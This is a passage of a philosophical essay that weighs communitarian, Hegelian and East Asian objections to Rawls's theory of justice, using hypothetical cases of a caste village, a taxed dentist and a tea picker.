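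The method depends on finding something an opponent already accepts. In "Explanation and Practical Reason" (1993), Taylor observes that people who defend atrocities rarely reject the ban on killing as such. They plead for exceptions, as the Nazis did when they denied that their victims were fully human, and a critic can attack the exceptions. But this reasoning may not settle a dispute if each side can explain the other's view as a mistake. For example, a traditionalist might say that the father has merely been worn down.

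### The caste society

If standards of justice are local, a society whose members all agree that it is just may have to count as just, however it treats them. Walzer accepted something close to this when he wrote that a society is just if its members live in a way that is faithful to their shared understandings, and that justice supports inequality in a caste society, where those understandings are hierarchical. If everyone in a village believed that birth determines what work a person should do and how much of the harvest he should receive, then on Walzer's account it would be unjust to share the grain equally. *Society against societies* infers from Walzer's view that no outsider could criticise such a village by comparing it with another society's understanding of justice.

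Dworkin thought this conflicted with our culture's more basic practice of asking whether our settled arrangements are fair. In his phrase, "justice is our critic not our mirror." He also associated respect for separate moral cultures with political conservatism. That charge does not fit Walzer's conclusions, which include support for a national health service, something the United States did not have. The charge of relativism is harder to answer, and in his July letter Walzer postponed the question of caste.

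Walzer had already given part of an answer in *Spheres of Justice*, where he says that if the lower castes were angry about their share of the grain, their understanding of justice would count too, and the village would not really agree. His 1985 lectures explain why people in their position are likely to have the words to express their anger. Following Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, he argues that every ruling group has to claim that it serves everyone, even if it rules for its own benefit, and so sets a standard that it will not meet. For example, the middle classes of the French Revolution used "equality" to mean equality before the law and careers open to talent, but socialists later used a wider meaning of the word against capitalism.

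India's history supports Walzer's expectation of dissent. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste that others treated as untouchable and later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, argued in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) that Hindus should reject the scriptures that justified caste. He became a Buddhist shortly before his death, and said that he had taken his ideals of liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha. But he thought that many Hindus correctly understood what caste meant to them, and that caste itself was wrong.

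Dissent is also an unreliable safeguard for the people who most need one. Priests may claim to serve everyone by teaching that each person's birth reflects his conduct in an earlier life. A critic who holds them to this teaching can expose a greedy priest without questioning whether a sweeper's son must be a sweeper. The sweeper may agree to this rule because he has heard nothing else since childhood, or because he is afraid. To discount his agreement, Walzer needs a standard of free agreement that the village may not accept.

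Walzer's other answer is a minimal moral code that almost every society recognises. It prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. He says that Spanish missionaries may have been right to oppose Aztec human sacrifice on this basis, although he thinks the argument mostly served to justify conquest. He cites the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who admitted that the Aztecs did not acknowledge natural law but held that outsiders could still protect the victims, many of whom were children. If Vitoria was right, some standards apply even to people who do not accept them. Walzer takes a similar position in *Thick and Thin* (1994). Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* explains that he treats equality in that book as a thin idea that recurs in almost every system of distribution and helps people to criticise gross injustice.

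The minimal code makes Walzer less of a relativist than Dworkin suggests, but it doesn't settle the case of the village. A caste system could feed everyone, physically hurt nobody and still require the sweeper's son to be a sweeper, without obviously breaking any of the code's prohibitions.

MacIntyre argues that a tradition can fail by its own standards. In what he calls an epistemological crisis, its members find that their methods no longer solve problems they themselves consider important. He takes his model from science. By the sixteenth century, astronomers who placed the earth at the centre of the universe could not reconcile their calculations with their own ideas about how the heavens should move. Galileo and his successors offered a better theory, which also explained why the old one had run into trouble. Similarly, people who learn a rival moral tradition from the inside may discover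 that it explains their own tradition's failures better than their own tradition does, which gives them reason to adopt it. MacIntyre says he is not a relativist, because people in a tradition claim that their beliefs are true, not just true for them, and such beliefs can turn out to be false.

Defenders of caste make claims that could fail in this way, for instance about rebirth and pollution. Taylor's method might also work, by showing that the reasons for treating some people as unclean depend on confusions that other villagers have left behind. But a tradition can be intellectually successful and still be cruel to some of its members, especially if they have no part in its arguments. MacIntyre explains how a society could come to see that it had been wrong, but he gives the sweeper no standard to appeal to before that happens.

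### Hegel on what exists and what is rational

Although Hegel also thinks that duties get their content from institutions, he would reject Walzer's definition of a just society. The preface to the *Philosophy of Right* contains his notorious statement that what is rational is actual and what is actual is rational, which many readers took as a defence of the Prussian state. But for Hegel an institution is actual only so far as it fulfils its rational purpose, somewhat as we say that a man who betrays his friends was never really a friend. He later explained that not everything that exists is actual, since much of it is accidental, and that anyone can see things around him that are not as they should be.

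In §3 of the same book, Hegel criticises legal historians who treat the origin of a law as its justification. He says that a law can be perfectly consistent with a society's other institutions and still be unjust. For example, laws based on Roman fathers' power over their children fitted well with the rest of Roman family law, but that power was so extensive that Hegel compares the children's position to slavery. He also notes that an appeal to origins can undermine the institution it is meant to defend. If monasteries are justified because they once cleared wasteland and copied manuscripts, that justification disappears when other people do this work.

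Hegel judges institutions by whether they realise freedom. For him this requires that people can own property, choose their work and whom to marry, understand the reasons for what society asks of them, and find their own good in the life they share with others. In §206 he objects to the Indian castes, as he does to Plato's *Republic*, because individuals cannot choose their own social position, and he would still object if the whole village agreed to the arrangement. Axel Honneth later based a method of social criticism on this part of Hegel's thought.

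Hegel thereby avoids the worst consequence of Walzer's theory, but he has to defend a standard that goes beyond any one community. He does so partly with a history of the world in which one person was free in the ancient East, some were free in Greece and Rome, and modern Europeans understood that everyone is. Few people would now accept this history, which ends with Hegel's own civilisation. He also restricted women to the family, so he did not apply the standard consistently even within modern Europe.

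A better argument can start from Walzer's own claim, borrowed from Scanlon, that morality grows out of our desire to justify ourselves to other people. If the priests explain to the sweeper why he must sweep, they treat him as someone who can judge reasons. Parents also give reasons to children whom they do not allow to decide, so this does not prove that the sweeper should be free to choose his work. The priests must still say why an adult who can follow their argument should be treated like a child. The argument needs neither a veil of ignorance nor Hegel's account of history, but it assumes that the sweeper is owed a justification, so it will not persuade a priest who thinks it enough to command him.

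### East Asian arguments

The political theorist Daniel A. Bell moved to Singapore after finishing a thesis defending communitarianism, expecting to find the theory in practice. In *A Communitarian Critique of Liberalism* (2005), he argues that the communitarians of the 1980s weakened their case with poor examples of non-liberal societies. MacIntyre's example was a small community whose members accept their roles without question, which is hard to imagine in a large industrial country. Walzer's example was the caste system, which many Indian thinkers regard as an unfortunate legacy. Bell is also unimpressed by the "Asian values" that Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and other officials invoked in the 1990s, because they were easy to dismiss as excuses for authoritarian rule. He finds better arguments among the region's independent intellectuals.

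One of these arguments is that societies may rank rights differently when those rights conflict. Americans may accept that some people go without health care if neither the constitution nor an elected majority supports providing it. Bell suggests that many Chinese people might accept restrictions on independent trade unions if economic development required them. The parties in Rawls's original position rank the basic liberties above economic gains without knowing which of these societies they belong to.

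Part of this difference may come from poverty, not culture. Rawls allowed a poor society to limit equal liberties if this was necessary to reach conditions in which everyone could enjoy them. To support the cultural argument, a society would have to be already rich and still prefer growth to free unions. South Korea shares much of China's Confucian heritage, yet hundreds of thousands of its workers went on strike in 1987, with independent unions among their demands. It is also hard to know how much support the restrictions have where the state bans such unions and controls the press, and Walzer's own emphasis on dissent is a reason to be careful about assuming that support.

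Another argument concerns how people justify rights. A critic of the government in Singapore may persuade more people by saying that democratic rights strengthen the family and the nation than by appealing to individual autonomy. Reformers can sensibly argue this way and still hold that everyone has the same rights. But the justification can affect what a right covers. If free speech matters because it strengthens families, it may not protect a daughter who publicly attacks her father's authority.

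Bell's third argument is that a culture can provide moral foundations for distinctive institutions. In societies influenced by Confucianism, most people believe that children have a profound duty to care for elderly parents. According to Bell, China, Japan and Singapore require children to support their parents financially, while South Korea and Hong Kong prefer tax breaks and housing benefits that help families care for parents at home. People there argue about which policy is better but take the duty for granted. He cites a 2001 newspaper report that 42 per cent of Asian-Americans helped care for or support their parents or other relatives, compared with fewer than one in five white Americans, so the attitude seems to persist after emigration.

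The duty to support one's parents is a much better example than caste, because readers outside the tradition can see what is good about it. It is also less damaging to Rawls, because his imagined legislators could pass laws enforcing it if they respected the basic liberties. People outside the tradition would also recognise the duty's limits. In Singapore, for example, a tribunal can reject a claim by a parent who abandoned or abused the child.

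Rawls moved some way towards these critics. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he said liberal countries should tolerate "decent" societies that are not democratic, provided they are peaceful, consult their members, pursue a common good and secure basic human rights. Bell thinks Rawls still treats such societies as second best. *Justice and communitarian identity politics* (2018) goes further and suggests that freedom of speech and the separation of church and state may be requirements of justice in the United States but not everywhere. This is more plausible for the separation of church and state than for freedom of speech. England has an established church and allows people to criticise it. A country that punishes its critics makes it harder to find out whether its people share the official values.

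Bell emphasises that there is little open disagreement about a core of human rights, including prohibitions on slavery, torture and systematic racial discrimination. Disputes begin outside this core, for instance over family law and criminal punishment. Taylor proposed in 1999 that representatives of different traditions should try to agree on norms while accepting that they will never agree on the reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a devout Muslim and a Western liberal may both reject cruel and unusual punishment but disagree about whether cutting off a thief's hand is cruel. Their shared norm cannot settle this, so they would have to discuss what the punishment does to the thief and whether the reasons for it are good, which brings back the disagreements Taylor hoped to leave aside.

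## Whether an imagined agreement binds and moves real people

Nora, a hypothetical dentist, earns 120,000 a year and spends 15,000 of it on a small theatre that she founded and that has never covered its costs. Parliament raises her taxes by 15,000 to top up low wages. The new law satisfies the difference principle, but Nora can no longer afford the theatre. Suppose that Rawls's principles also fit her country's traditions, so she cannot object as Walzer or MacIntyre would. She can still challenge the principles' authority, because she never agreed to them, and question their power to motivate, because she doubts that people in her position will willingly live by them. An answer to one objection need not answer the other, because the rules people obey are often not the ones that bind them.

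### Contract as a model of the state

Hegel thought that people who base the state's authority on a contract misunderstand both contracts and states. In §75 of the *Philosophy of Right*, he says that a contract arises from a choice that either side could have refused to make. It creates a will that the two sides share but that does not hold for everybody, and it concerns a single external thing that its owner can give up. Nora's sale of her car fits this description, but her citizenship does not, because she has been a citizen since birth, she cannot sell her vote, and the law applies equally to people with whom she would never have made a bargain. Hegel rejects Kant's description of marriage as a contract on similar grounds, though he accepts that a marriage begins with two people's choice, whereas membership of a state usually does not begin with a choice at all.

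Hegel also had a historical reason for keeping contract out of politics. In the Middle Ages, powerful people held political rights as private property and made private terms with their rulers. A lord might own the right to judge disputes in a valley much as he owned its mill. As Benhabib explains in *Obligation, contract and exchange*, Hegel thought treating public powers this way had helped to keep Germany fragmented. Modern states put these powers under general laws, so nobody could own or sell them. Hegel accused contract theorists of repeating the medieval mistake, because they too applied the rules of private property to public authority.

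A contract also depends on rules that it cannot create. If Nora contracts to buy a dental practice, she acquires it only because the law already recognises her and the seller as persons who can own things. Benhabib stresses that, for Hegel, people must have this standing before they can make a valid contract, so they cannot get it from one. Locke would have disagreed, since he thought that a bargain between a Swiss and an Indian in the American woods would bind them without any state. But even that bargain would rest on a prior moral rule that people should keep their word.

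In §258 Hegel adds that if the state exists only to protect its members' property and personal freedom, membership becomes optional. Someone who thought she could protect herself more easily in another way would have no reason to stay. Hegel replies that people become full individuals only as members of a state, and that reason requires them to found one where none exists. He goes too far when he says that nobody may leave a state without its permission, because a government that locks people in cannot treat their presence as a sign that they accept it. But even when people have a right to leave, staying does not amount to consent. Hume compared the subject of a state to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

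These objections count against theories in which people really join a state by agreement, but Kant's contract is different. Benhabib notes that he treats it as a legal fiction for testing governments, which are legitimate if free and rational people would accept their principles. Applying this test doesn't require anyone to join or leave a state. Benhabib also finds it ironic that Hegel keeps the contract theorists' conclusion that public authority must recognise individuals as persons with rights. The dispute is then about whether an agreement, real or imagined, adds anything to that recognition.

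### Dworkin on hypothetical consent

In *The Original Position*, a 1973 review of Rawls, Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract has no binding force of its own because it "is no contract at all." Suppose that on Monday I do not know what my painting is worth and would have sold it to you for $100. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. You cannot make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that I would have accepted on Monday.

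This example is awkward for Rawls because the seller's ignorance explains why he would have agreed. Nora might say that she, too, would have accepted the difference principle only while she did not know that she was a well-paid dentist. Rawls can reply that the painting's value is relevant to a fair price, whereas Nora's good fortune is irrelevant to the choice of principles. But this reply relies on a judgement about fairness, and her supposed consent adds nothing to the argument.

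Dworkin still saw a use for hypothetical agreements. Suppose two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can sensibly tell him that he would have agreed to abandon such a hand if asked before the game. This does not commit him to anything, but it shows him that abandoning the hand is fair and that he resists only because he stands to win. Dworkin concluded that Rawls's contract must rest on a deeper principle, which he identified as a right to equal concern and respect.

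Hypothetical consent sometimes seems to carry more weight than this, as when a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would agree if she could. But the surgeon is trying to respect that patient's own values, and would need a different justification for giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had always refused it. The parties know nothing of Nora's values, so they cannot speak for her as a friend at the bedside could.

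Rawls anticipated the question in *A Theory of Justice*, where he writes that it is natural to ask why we should take any interest in an agreement nobody ever makes. He answers that we do in fact accept the conditions that the original position combines, or that philosophical argument might persuade us to. Nora may agree, for example, that nobody should design tax law to suit his own income. If she does, she can learn from the parties' reasoning what else she is committed to. This makes the original position more useful than Dworkin's poker remark, because few people can see at once what a whole set of such conditions implies. But it has only as much authority for Nora as the conditions do, and she may reject one of them.

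Rawls also claims more than this argument can support. He says that a society that satisfies his principles comes as close as a society can to a voluntary scheme, and that in this sense its members' obligations are self-imposed. But Nora has not imposed any obligations on herself; at most, her society imposes terms on her that she could not fairly object to.

Elsewhere in the book Rawls gives a better explanation of why Nora must comply. People have a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to them, whether or not they have consented. The parties choose this duty along with the principles of justice, but once again their choice matters because of the reasons behind it. A. John Simmons objected in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that such a duty does not tie people to their own state. If Nora lives in Norway and Denmark is equally just, the duty does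 not explain why she owes her taxes to Norway. Norwegian law claims to apply to her, but that is not enough, since any organisation could claim the same.

A Hegelian can answer easily that Nora is Norwegian, and that her citizenship, like being somebody's daughter, comes with duties. Jeremy Waldron's more Kantian answer, in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993), is that people who live side by side will come into conflict over land and resources, so they need common rules with each other before they need any with strangers far away. This explains why Nora should obey Norwegian law while she lives in Norway, but not why many Norwegians abroad still feel responsible for what their country does. Hegel's account explains that better.

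### Rawls's reply to Hegel

Rawls replied to Hegel's criticism in the final part of an essay that he later reprinted as a lecture in *Political Liberalism*. According to Peddle's *Hegel's Political Ideal* (2000), Rawls considers there the charges that contract theory mistakes the state for a private association, lets private interests determine the law, extends ideas from economic life to the state, cannot express how people are embedded in a society, and ignores their social nature.

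Rawls's main answer is that his contract has a special subject, the basic structure of society. Rawls (1978) argues in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that this structure is the first subject of justice, and that private contracts made within it cannot keep it fair by themselves. In a valley of fifty equal farms, for example, one family might buy all the others over three generations, in honest sales at good prices. The sellers' grandchildren would then have to work for that family or leave, although nobody had cheated anybody. Rawls thinks that free exchange tends to erode fairness in this way, so a society needs taxes, inheritance laws and other public rules to correct the results. He agrees with Hegel that the rules of the market are no model for the state, and directs the point against libertarians such as Nozick, who see the state as a network of private agreements.

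Rawls also denies that citizens can bargain over their membership of society. Nora can ask what her dental practice would earn without her, and demand a share of the profits in return for staying. She cannot ask what she would have earned outside all society, because she would have had no training, no patients and perhaps no recognisable ambitions. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued against the difference principle by distinguishing what people gain through society from what they would have had in a state of nature. Rawls suggests in a note that this objection loses its force if the distinction has no useful meaning. On this view, Nora cannot object that society has taken part of an income she brought with her.

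The agreement is supposed to display reasons, and Rawls distinguishes it even from other hypothetical agreements. A libertarian may describe how a state could have arisen from fair exchanges, and that could actually happen. The procedure in the original position could not, because nobody can forget who they are and keep a general knowledge of economics. Rawls does not regret this, because any real bargain would reflect the advantages that people happened to have when they made it. In a passage that Peddle quotes, he writes that "We cannot by actual agreement get beyond happenstance."

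This is a good reply to most of the charges. Rawls's contract does not make membership optional, and he can accept that society forms people's characters and aims. He even uses this influence as a reason for making institutions the subject of justice, because institutions that shape people so deeply need a justification that people can examine. But the reply succeeds by giving up the idea that the contract creates an obligation, so it does not rebut Dworkin.

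Peddle objects that Rawls unites morality and self-interest only in a representation, and cannot find that unity in the political life of an actual people. Rawls chooses the Supreme Court as the institution that embodies public reason, and suggests that citizens test their arguments by imagining them as a judicial opinion. Peddle replies that the United States Constitution as a whole embodies public reason better. Congress represents particular interests, the president gives the government energy, and each branch learns about the common good by dealing with the others. A state that people know mainly through judges correcting injustices would look to them like "a hollow coercive shell."

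Part of this criticism does not apply to Rawls. Peddle says Rawls needs an activist court to correct the distribution of goods, but Rawls gives that work chiefly to legislators and did not think judges should enforce the difference principle as constitutional law. He also wrote that the Constitution is ultimately what the people, acting through the other branches, allow the Court to say it is. Peddle's own view has a difficulty that Rawls's avoids. The original Constitution protected slavery, so someone who finds the common good in it needs a reason to hold that some of its clauses express that good and others violate it.

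Peddle is more convincing about the distance between citizens and the principles. Nora may follow every step of Rawls's reply and admit that she has no fair objection to the tax, but she could still see the principles as terms that other people enforce.

### Absolute freedom and the Terror

Hegel thought the French Revolution had shown what can happen when people try to live by a general will alone. In the *Phenomenology*, published 13 years after the Terror ended, he analyses an attitude he calls absolute freedom. Someone with this attitude accepts a law only if he has willed it himself, as the will of everyone. A representative's vote on his behalf does not satisfy him. He cannot be content as a farmer or a magistrate either, because any such position would confine him to one part of the common work.

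However, a state can act only through the decisions of particular people. As soon as somebody governs, everyone else is excluded from governing, and the rulers look like a faction that has won. Because the rulers claim to act for the whole people, they regard opposition as treason, even when the opponents have done nothing, and suspicion replaces proof. Hegel is probably thinking of the Law of Suspects of September 1793, which allowed the authorities to arrest people whose remarks or connections marked them as enemies of liberty. He argues that absolute freedom can only destroy, since it has abolished every institution through which it could do something constructive, and that its killings involve no more thought than cutting the head off a cabbage.

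In §258 of the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel praises Rousseau for making will the principle of the state, but says that Rousseau reduced the state to a contract between individual wills. According to Hegel, when people with such ideas gained power, they tried to rebuild a great country from pure thought, and the attempt ended in terror.

This argument is one-sided as history. France was also fighting a foreign war and a civil war, and food was short. The Americans had adopted a constitution based on abstract principles a few years earlier without a comparable terror. The argument also describes Rawls's theory poorly. The parties' agreement does not authorise anyone to rule, and the basic liberties protect people who oppose its results. Nora may attack the difference principle in print, campaign against the tax, and vote for a party that would repeal it.

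Hegel does identify a real danger in claims about what everyone would will. A minister who told Nora that she had already agreed to the tax, and that only selfishness kept her from seeing it, would be treating her disagreement as a character flaw. Rawls's theory gives her rights against such a minister, but its language of agreement makes the minister's claim easier to express.

Hegel also argues, independently of the Terror, that people cannot devote themselves to a will that belongs to everyone in general. They need a particular place from which to contribute, and he expected them to find one in families, occupations and corporations, his term for associations that looked after the members of a trade. A citizen has no such place if her only link to the state is that she would have chosen its principles under other circumstances.

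### Impartial demands and personal projects

Bernard Williams, who also criticised Rawls's approach to politics, raised a related problem about individuals. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) he argued that some projects and attachments, which he called ground projects, give a person a reason to go on living at all. Utilitarianism may require someone to abandon such a project whenever this would produce more good overall, and Williams thought that Kantian morality could also conflict with it because it demands impartiality. He argued that at some point it becomes unreasonable to expect a person to give up, for the sake of an impartially good world, what makes him want to be in it.

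In Williams's best-known example, a man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. A philosopher might justify saving her by a principle that permits people to save their spouses in such cases. Williams replied that a man who reasoned this way would have "one thought too many." His wife might reasonably hope that he saved her simply because she was his wife.

Rawls has an easy answer to the example, because the difference principle does not tell people whom to rescue. It applies to institutions, which leave Nora free to spend her evenings and after-tax income on whatever she loves, whether or not this helps the poor. But the tax still forces her theatre to close, and if the theatre is her ground project, Williams's worry applies to the tax too.

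Rawls would reply that citizens are responsible for their aims and should adjust them to the income they can fairly expect. This is reasonable for a student choosing a career under a settled tax law. It is harsher for Nora, who built the theatre under the old law, and this gives Parliament a reason to introduce the tax gradually, but not to exempt her. A hospital porter may also have a project that would make his life worth living, but never have had the money or free time to begin it. Impartial principles often conflict with one person's projects because other people have projects as well, and Williams's argument does not show that Nora's should come first just because she could already afford hers.

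### What the parties can promise

The original position includes a test of whether principles are too demanding, because the parties may not accept terms that the people they represent could not keep. Rawls calls the difficulties of keeping agreed terms the strains of commitment. Because of these strains, he doubts that people would willingly accept a lifelong loss so that others could gain more. The losers would have to identify with the winners' interests to a degree that he considers unrealistic.

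In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, Rawls distinguishes two ways people react when the strain is too great. They may become resentful and ready to use violence, or they may withdraw from public life, feeling that the society's principles are not theirs. Rawls thinks an income high enough to meet basic needs might prevent the violence but would not prevent the withdrawal. Hegel had described something very similar in §244 of the *Philosophy of Right*. He says there that poor people become a rabble only when they also lose their self-respect and feel inner anger against the rich, the society and the government.

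The argument from strain is strong against a utilitarianism that would sacrifice some people's liberties or leave them destitute. It is weaker against a rule that guarantees the liberties and a generous minimum and then maximises average income. The poor could probably live with such a rule, and Nora would find it easier to accept than the difference principle. Rawls can reply that she is still among the most fortunate and can see how her loss helps people with less. But he admitted in the *Restatement* that his case against this kind of mixed rule was less decisive than his case against utilitarianism.

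Rawls also requires publicity, which means that everyone knows the principles and the reasons for them. A utilitarian government might produce more happiness if most citizens believed in absolute rights and only a few officials knew that the real principle was utility. Rawls's parties cannot choose such an arrangement, because it works only while people misunderstand it. Publicity also affects motivation. Nora can see that other people pay, and the porter can see that nobody regards his low wage as an acceptable price for somebody else's larger gain. This supports his self-respect, and people who respect themselves cooperate more easily. But publicity can increase resentment if Nora understands the reason for the tax and still rejects it, because she then knows exactly what she objects to.

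### How people acquire a sense of justice

Rawls still has to show that anyone will want to be just, and in the last part of *A Theory of Justice* he tries to do so with a three-stage theory of moral development. For example, Nora's parents love her and plainly care about her good, so she comes to love and trust them, and feels guilty when she disobeys. Later she joins a school orchestra and then a dental practice. The other members do their share when they could have left it to her, so she grows attached to them and wants to do hers. Finally, she notices that she and the people she cares about have benefited from fair institutions, and she becomes attached to the principles behind them. She would now feel guilty about evading taxes, even though the people she would harm are strangers.

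Rawls calls principles stable if people who live under just institutions acquire the corresponding sense of justice and want to maintain those institutions. According to Lange's *Exploring the Theme of Reflective Stability* (2009), Rawls also assumes that adults will examine the sense of justice they grew up with, so principles pass the test only if people keep it after reflection. The test is a thought experiment, but some evidence bears on the psychology it assumes. In *Making and Breaking Social Capital* (2005), Staffan Kumlin and Bo Rothstein found that Swedes who had dealt with universal welfare services tended to trust other people more, while those who had dealt with means-tested programmes tended to trust them less. Rawls would expect roughly this result if universal services treat people as equals and means tests treat them as suspects. But the study used surveys, and people who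 apply for means-tested help may have had other reasons for distrust.

Rawls at first added a Kantian argument that, according to Rainer Forst's *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View*, free and equal rational beings want to be just because being just expresses their nature. Nora would then have a reason to pay even if she had to give up her theatre, because paying would most fully express her nature. Not every citizen can believe this. A devout Catholic, for example, may think that she expresses her nature by loving God. Rawls later called the society he had described in *A Theory of Justice* impossible, because all its members affirm the same liberal doctrine, while free people will always hold different ones.

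In *Political Liberalism* he hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same principles for different reasons. The Catholic may support religious liberty because she thinks faith must be free, and Nora because she thinks people should make their own lives. This answers Williams better than the Kantian reply does, because people's motives for justice can come from the convictions that already give their lives a point, and they need not care most about being free and equal rational beings. But the result is less certain, since a religion or a personal philosophy may support only part of what the principles require. Nora's belief that people should make their own lives gives her a clear reason to defend free speech but a much less clear reason to give up her theatre.

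### How much of the answer is Hegelian

Rawls's account of motivation owes a good deal to Hegel. Rawls traces a person's moral development from the family through associations to the institutions of a whole society, much as Hegel moves from the family through economic life to the state. In both accounts, people learn to be just by living with others, and their reflection begins from habits they already have. Rawls said in his published lectures that he had learned much from both Kant and Hegel in writing *A Theory of Justice*. Gledhill, in *Political Theory and Social Practices*, describes Rawls's later theory as "Hegelianized Kantianism."

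Lange shows how closely Rawls studied Hegel's idea of reconciliation. Hegel thought ancient Greek life could not survive once people began to reflect on it. Modern people reflect too, and this may alienate them at first, because they focus on one frustrating institution and lose sight of the whole. Hegel's remedy is more reflection, which should lead them to see that their institutions make them free. Rawls insists that reconciliation in this sense means affirming a society, not resigning oneself to it. He offers something similar to citizens who are frustrated that others do not share their beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they can see this diversity as the result of a freer society and as something that can help sustain one.

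But Rawls uses stability to test principles that the parties have already chosen on other grounds, so he does not treat people's attachment to their institutions as proof that the institutions are just. A caste society might also teach children to love their parents, trust their neighbours and accept their place. Hegel thought that the essential institutions of a modern state already realised freedom, and that philosophers should help people to understand them. As Lange points out, Rawls does not claim that existing democracies are just. Nora may therefore examine her society's institutions as carefully as Hegel wanted and still conclude that they need to change.

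This leaves Rawls with a problem that Hegel largely avoids. Rawls's citizens acquire a sense of justice by growing up under just institutions, but the people who first establish such institutions have not grown up under them. In *Political Liberalism* he answers with the history of religious toleration. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants accepted toleration only because neither side could win. Their descendants lived under tolerant constitutions, came to value them, and adjusted religious beliefs that conflicted with them. The story is rather Hegelian, and Lange quotes Rawls's remark that Martin Luther, "one of the most intolerant of men," became an agent of modern liberty without intending to.

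Peddle objects that it gives religion too passive a role, since Protestant ideas about conscience had helped to produce American liberty. Roger Williams, who founded Providence in 1636 as a refuge for dissenters, supports Peddle's point, because he defended toleration on the ground that God does not want forced worship. If Peddle is right, people's existing convictions can move them towards liberal principles before any liberal institutions have educated them. The history of toleration gives less reason to hope that people will accept the difference principle, because each church could fear that it might one day be the persecuted minority, whereas Nora has little reason to expect that she will ever need a supplement to low wages.

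## The Kantian defence of abstraction and its rivals

Most of the objections to Rawls share the complaint that an idealised procedure leaves too much out. Kantians reply that all reasoning leaves things out, and that people who disagree about religion or family life can share principles only if the principles do not depend on what divides them. Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who wrote her doctorate under Rawls, develops this reply in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989). She thinks critics of abstraction usually have a good objection to idealisation instead, and that this objection applies to Rawls.

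### Abstraction and idealisation

In O'Neill's terms, someone abstracts when she leaves a fact out of her argument, so that her conclusion does not depend on it. Someone idealises when her argument relies on a description that is false of the people it concerns, and then the argument does not apply to them. An accountant who adds up a shop's sales without recording the colour of the goods is abstracting. If she assumes that every customer who bought on credit will pay, she is idealising, and her total may be badly wrong. O'Neill does not object to abstraction, which nobody who uses language can avoid.

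Grace, a hypothetical tea picker, works for a foreign company, grows food on land registered in her husband's name, and looks after three children. The household has five members and a cash income of 10 a day, so an official who divides the income equally credits each of them with 2. If Grace's husband keeps 4 for himself, the other four have only 1.50 each, and the official was wrong to assume that the family pools its income. O'Neill describes how easily such assumptions go unnoticed. Grace's low wage may seem harmless because she has a husband to provide for her, and her dependence on him may seem harmless because she earns a wage.

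O'Neill thinks that idealisation tends to favour people who already resemble the ideal. For example, a theory that assumes people are self-sufficient suits a man whose meals someone else cooks, and it makes the person who cooks them look like a defective version of him. But O'Neill does not think communitarianism would serve women better. Local traditions may confine them to the home, and Walzer holds that duties of distributive justice stop at the borders of a political community, although a woman's wage may depend on decisions made in other countries.

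### The original position, feature by feature

The veil of ignorance over class, race, sex and talent is an abstraction. Nobody has ever been as ignorant as the parties, but the principles do not depend on anyone having been. O'Neill accepts that Rawls tried to avoid an extravagant view of human beings by giving the parties less knowledge than real people have. Hiding conceptions of the good is also an abstraction, until Rawls adds the claim that every citizen wants more of the primary goods. If that claim is false of some citizens, he has idealised them.

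O'Neill's *Constructivism in Ethics*, from the same year, contains further charges, which Marey (2021) sets out in *On Onora O'Neill's Critique of Rawls, and on Rawls' non-Kantianism*. One is that Rawls treats people and their desires as independent of one another, which is true of nobody. Rawls can reply that only the parties, not actual citizens, are mutually disinterested, but the assumption of independence also affects how he measures shares. If Grace feeds her children before herself, her 1.50 a day overstates what she has to live on.

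Rawls's early suggestion that the parties might be heads of families is the clearest idealisation. According to O'Neill, it assumes that there is some just form of family in which one member can speak for the others. Grace asks whether her own family is like that, but the suggestion excludes her question from the start.

Rawls admits to several other idealisations. In *Justice As Fairness*, he says he forms the idea of citizens as free and equal by "idealizing and simplifying in various ways." He assumes that all citizens can cooperate fully throughout their lives, and leaves aside permanent disabilities severe enough to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* adds that the parties must assume strict compliance, which means that everyone will obey the principles they choose, although no actual society could be perfectly just.

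The usual defence of abstraction is that one should solve the simple case first, as a physicist works out how a ball falls in a vacuum before allowing for air resistance. According to *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization*, Rawls hopes that ideal theory will turn people's confused and emotionally charged ideas about justice into explicit principles by tracing them back to a conception of fairness. But Marey quotes the philosopher Charles Mills, who objected that ideal theorists treat oppression as a mere deviation from the ideal and so never study how it works. She also quotes Elizabeth Anderson's warning that if theorists have not anticipated some form of injustice, they may build it into their ideal.

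Whether an idealisation does harm depends on whether one can correct it later. Rawls can drop the assumption of strict compliance when he turns to criminal law, and his principles may survive the change. He could not have corrected the heads-of-families assumption later, because parties who spoke for whole households would never have considered how a household divides its money. O'Neill's distinction therefore helps identify the suspect assumptions, but one still has to examine each to see what difference it makes.

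### Principles that everyone could adopt

O'Neill tries to show that a Kantian can abstract without idealising. She begins with many different agents who share a world and are neither ideally rational nor independent of one another, and asks which basic principles all of them could adopt. They could not all adopt a principle of deceiving others, because nobody would then trust anyone and no deception could succeed. They could not all adopt a principle of coercion either, because those being coerced could not act on it. Justice therefore requires at least that people and institutions reject both principles. Like Korsgaard, O'Neill looks for a conflict between what an agent plans to do and a world in which everyone acts the same way.

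O'Neill also answers people who would exclude someone like Grace from the start. The tea company relies on Grace to understand instructions, keep to a contract and work with others. O'Neill argues that it would be bad faith to depend on these abilities and then deny that anyone can owe Grace justice. The inhabitants of the ancient Andes and of Anglo-Saxon England owed each other nothing because they could not interact, but nobody in today's world economy can say the same about its poorest workers.

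O'Neill proposes applying such general principles by asking whether the people an arrangement constrains could refuse or renegotiate any parts that could be different. Suppose Grace has agreed to work twelve hours a day. If the company is the only employer in the district and she has no savings, her agreement does nothing to justify the hours. The same contract might be fair to someone with two other offers. O'Neill concludes that justice requires more of those who deal with vulnerable people, who are easier to deceive and pressure.

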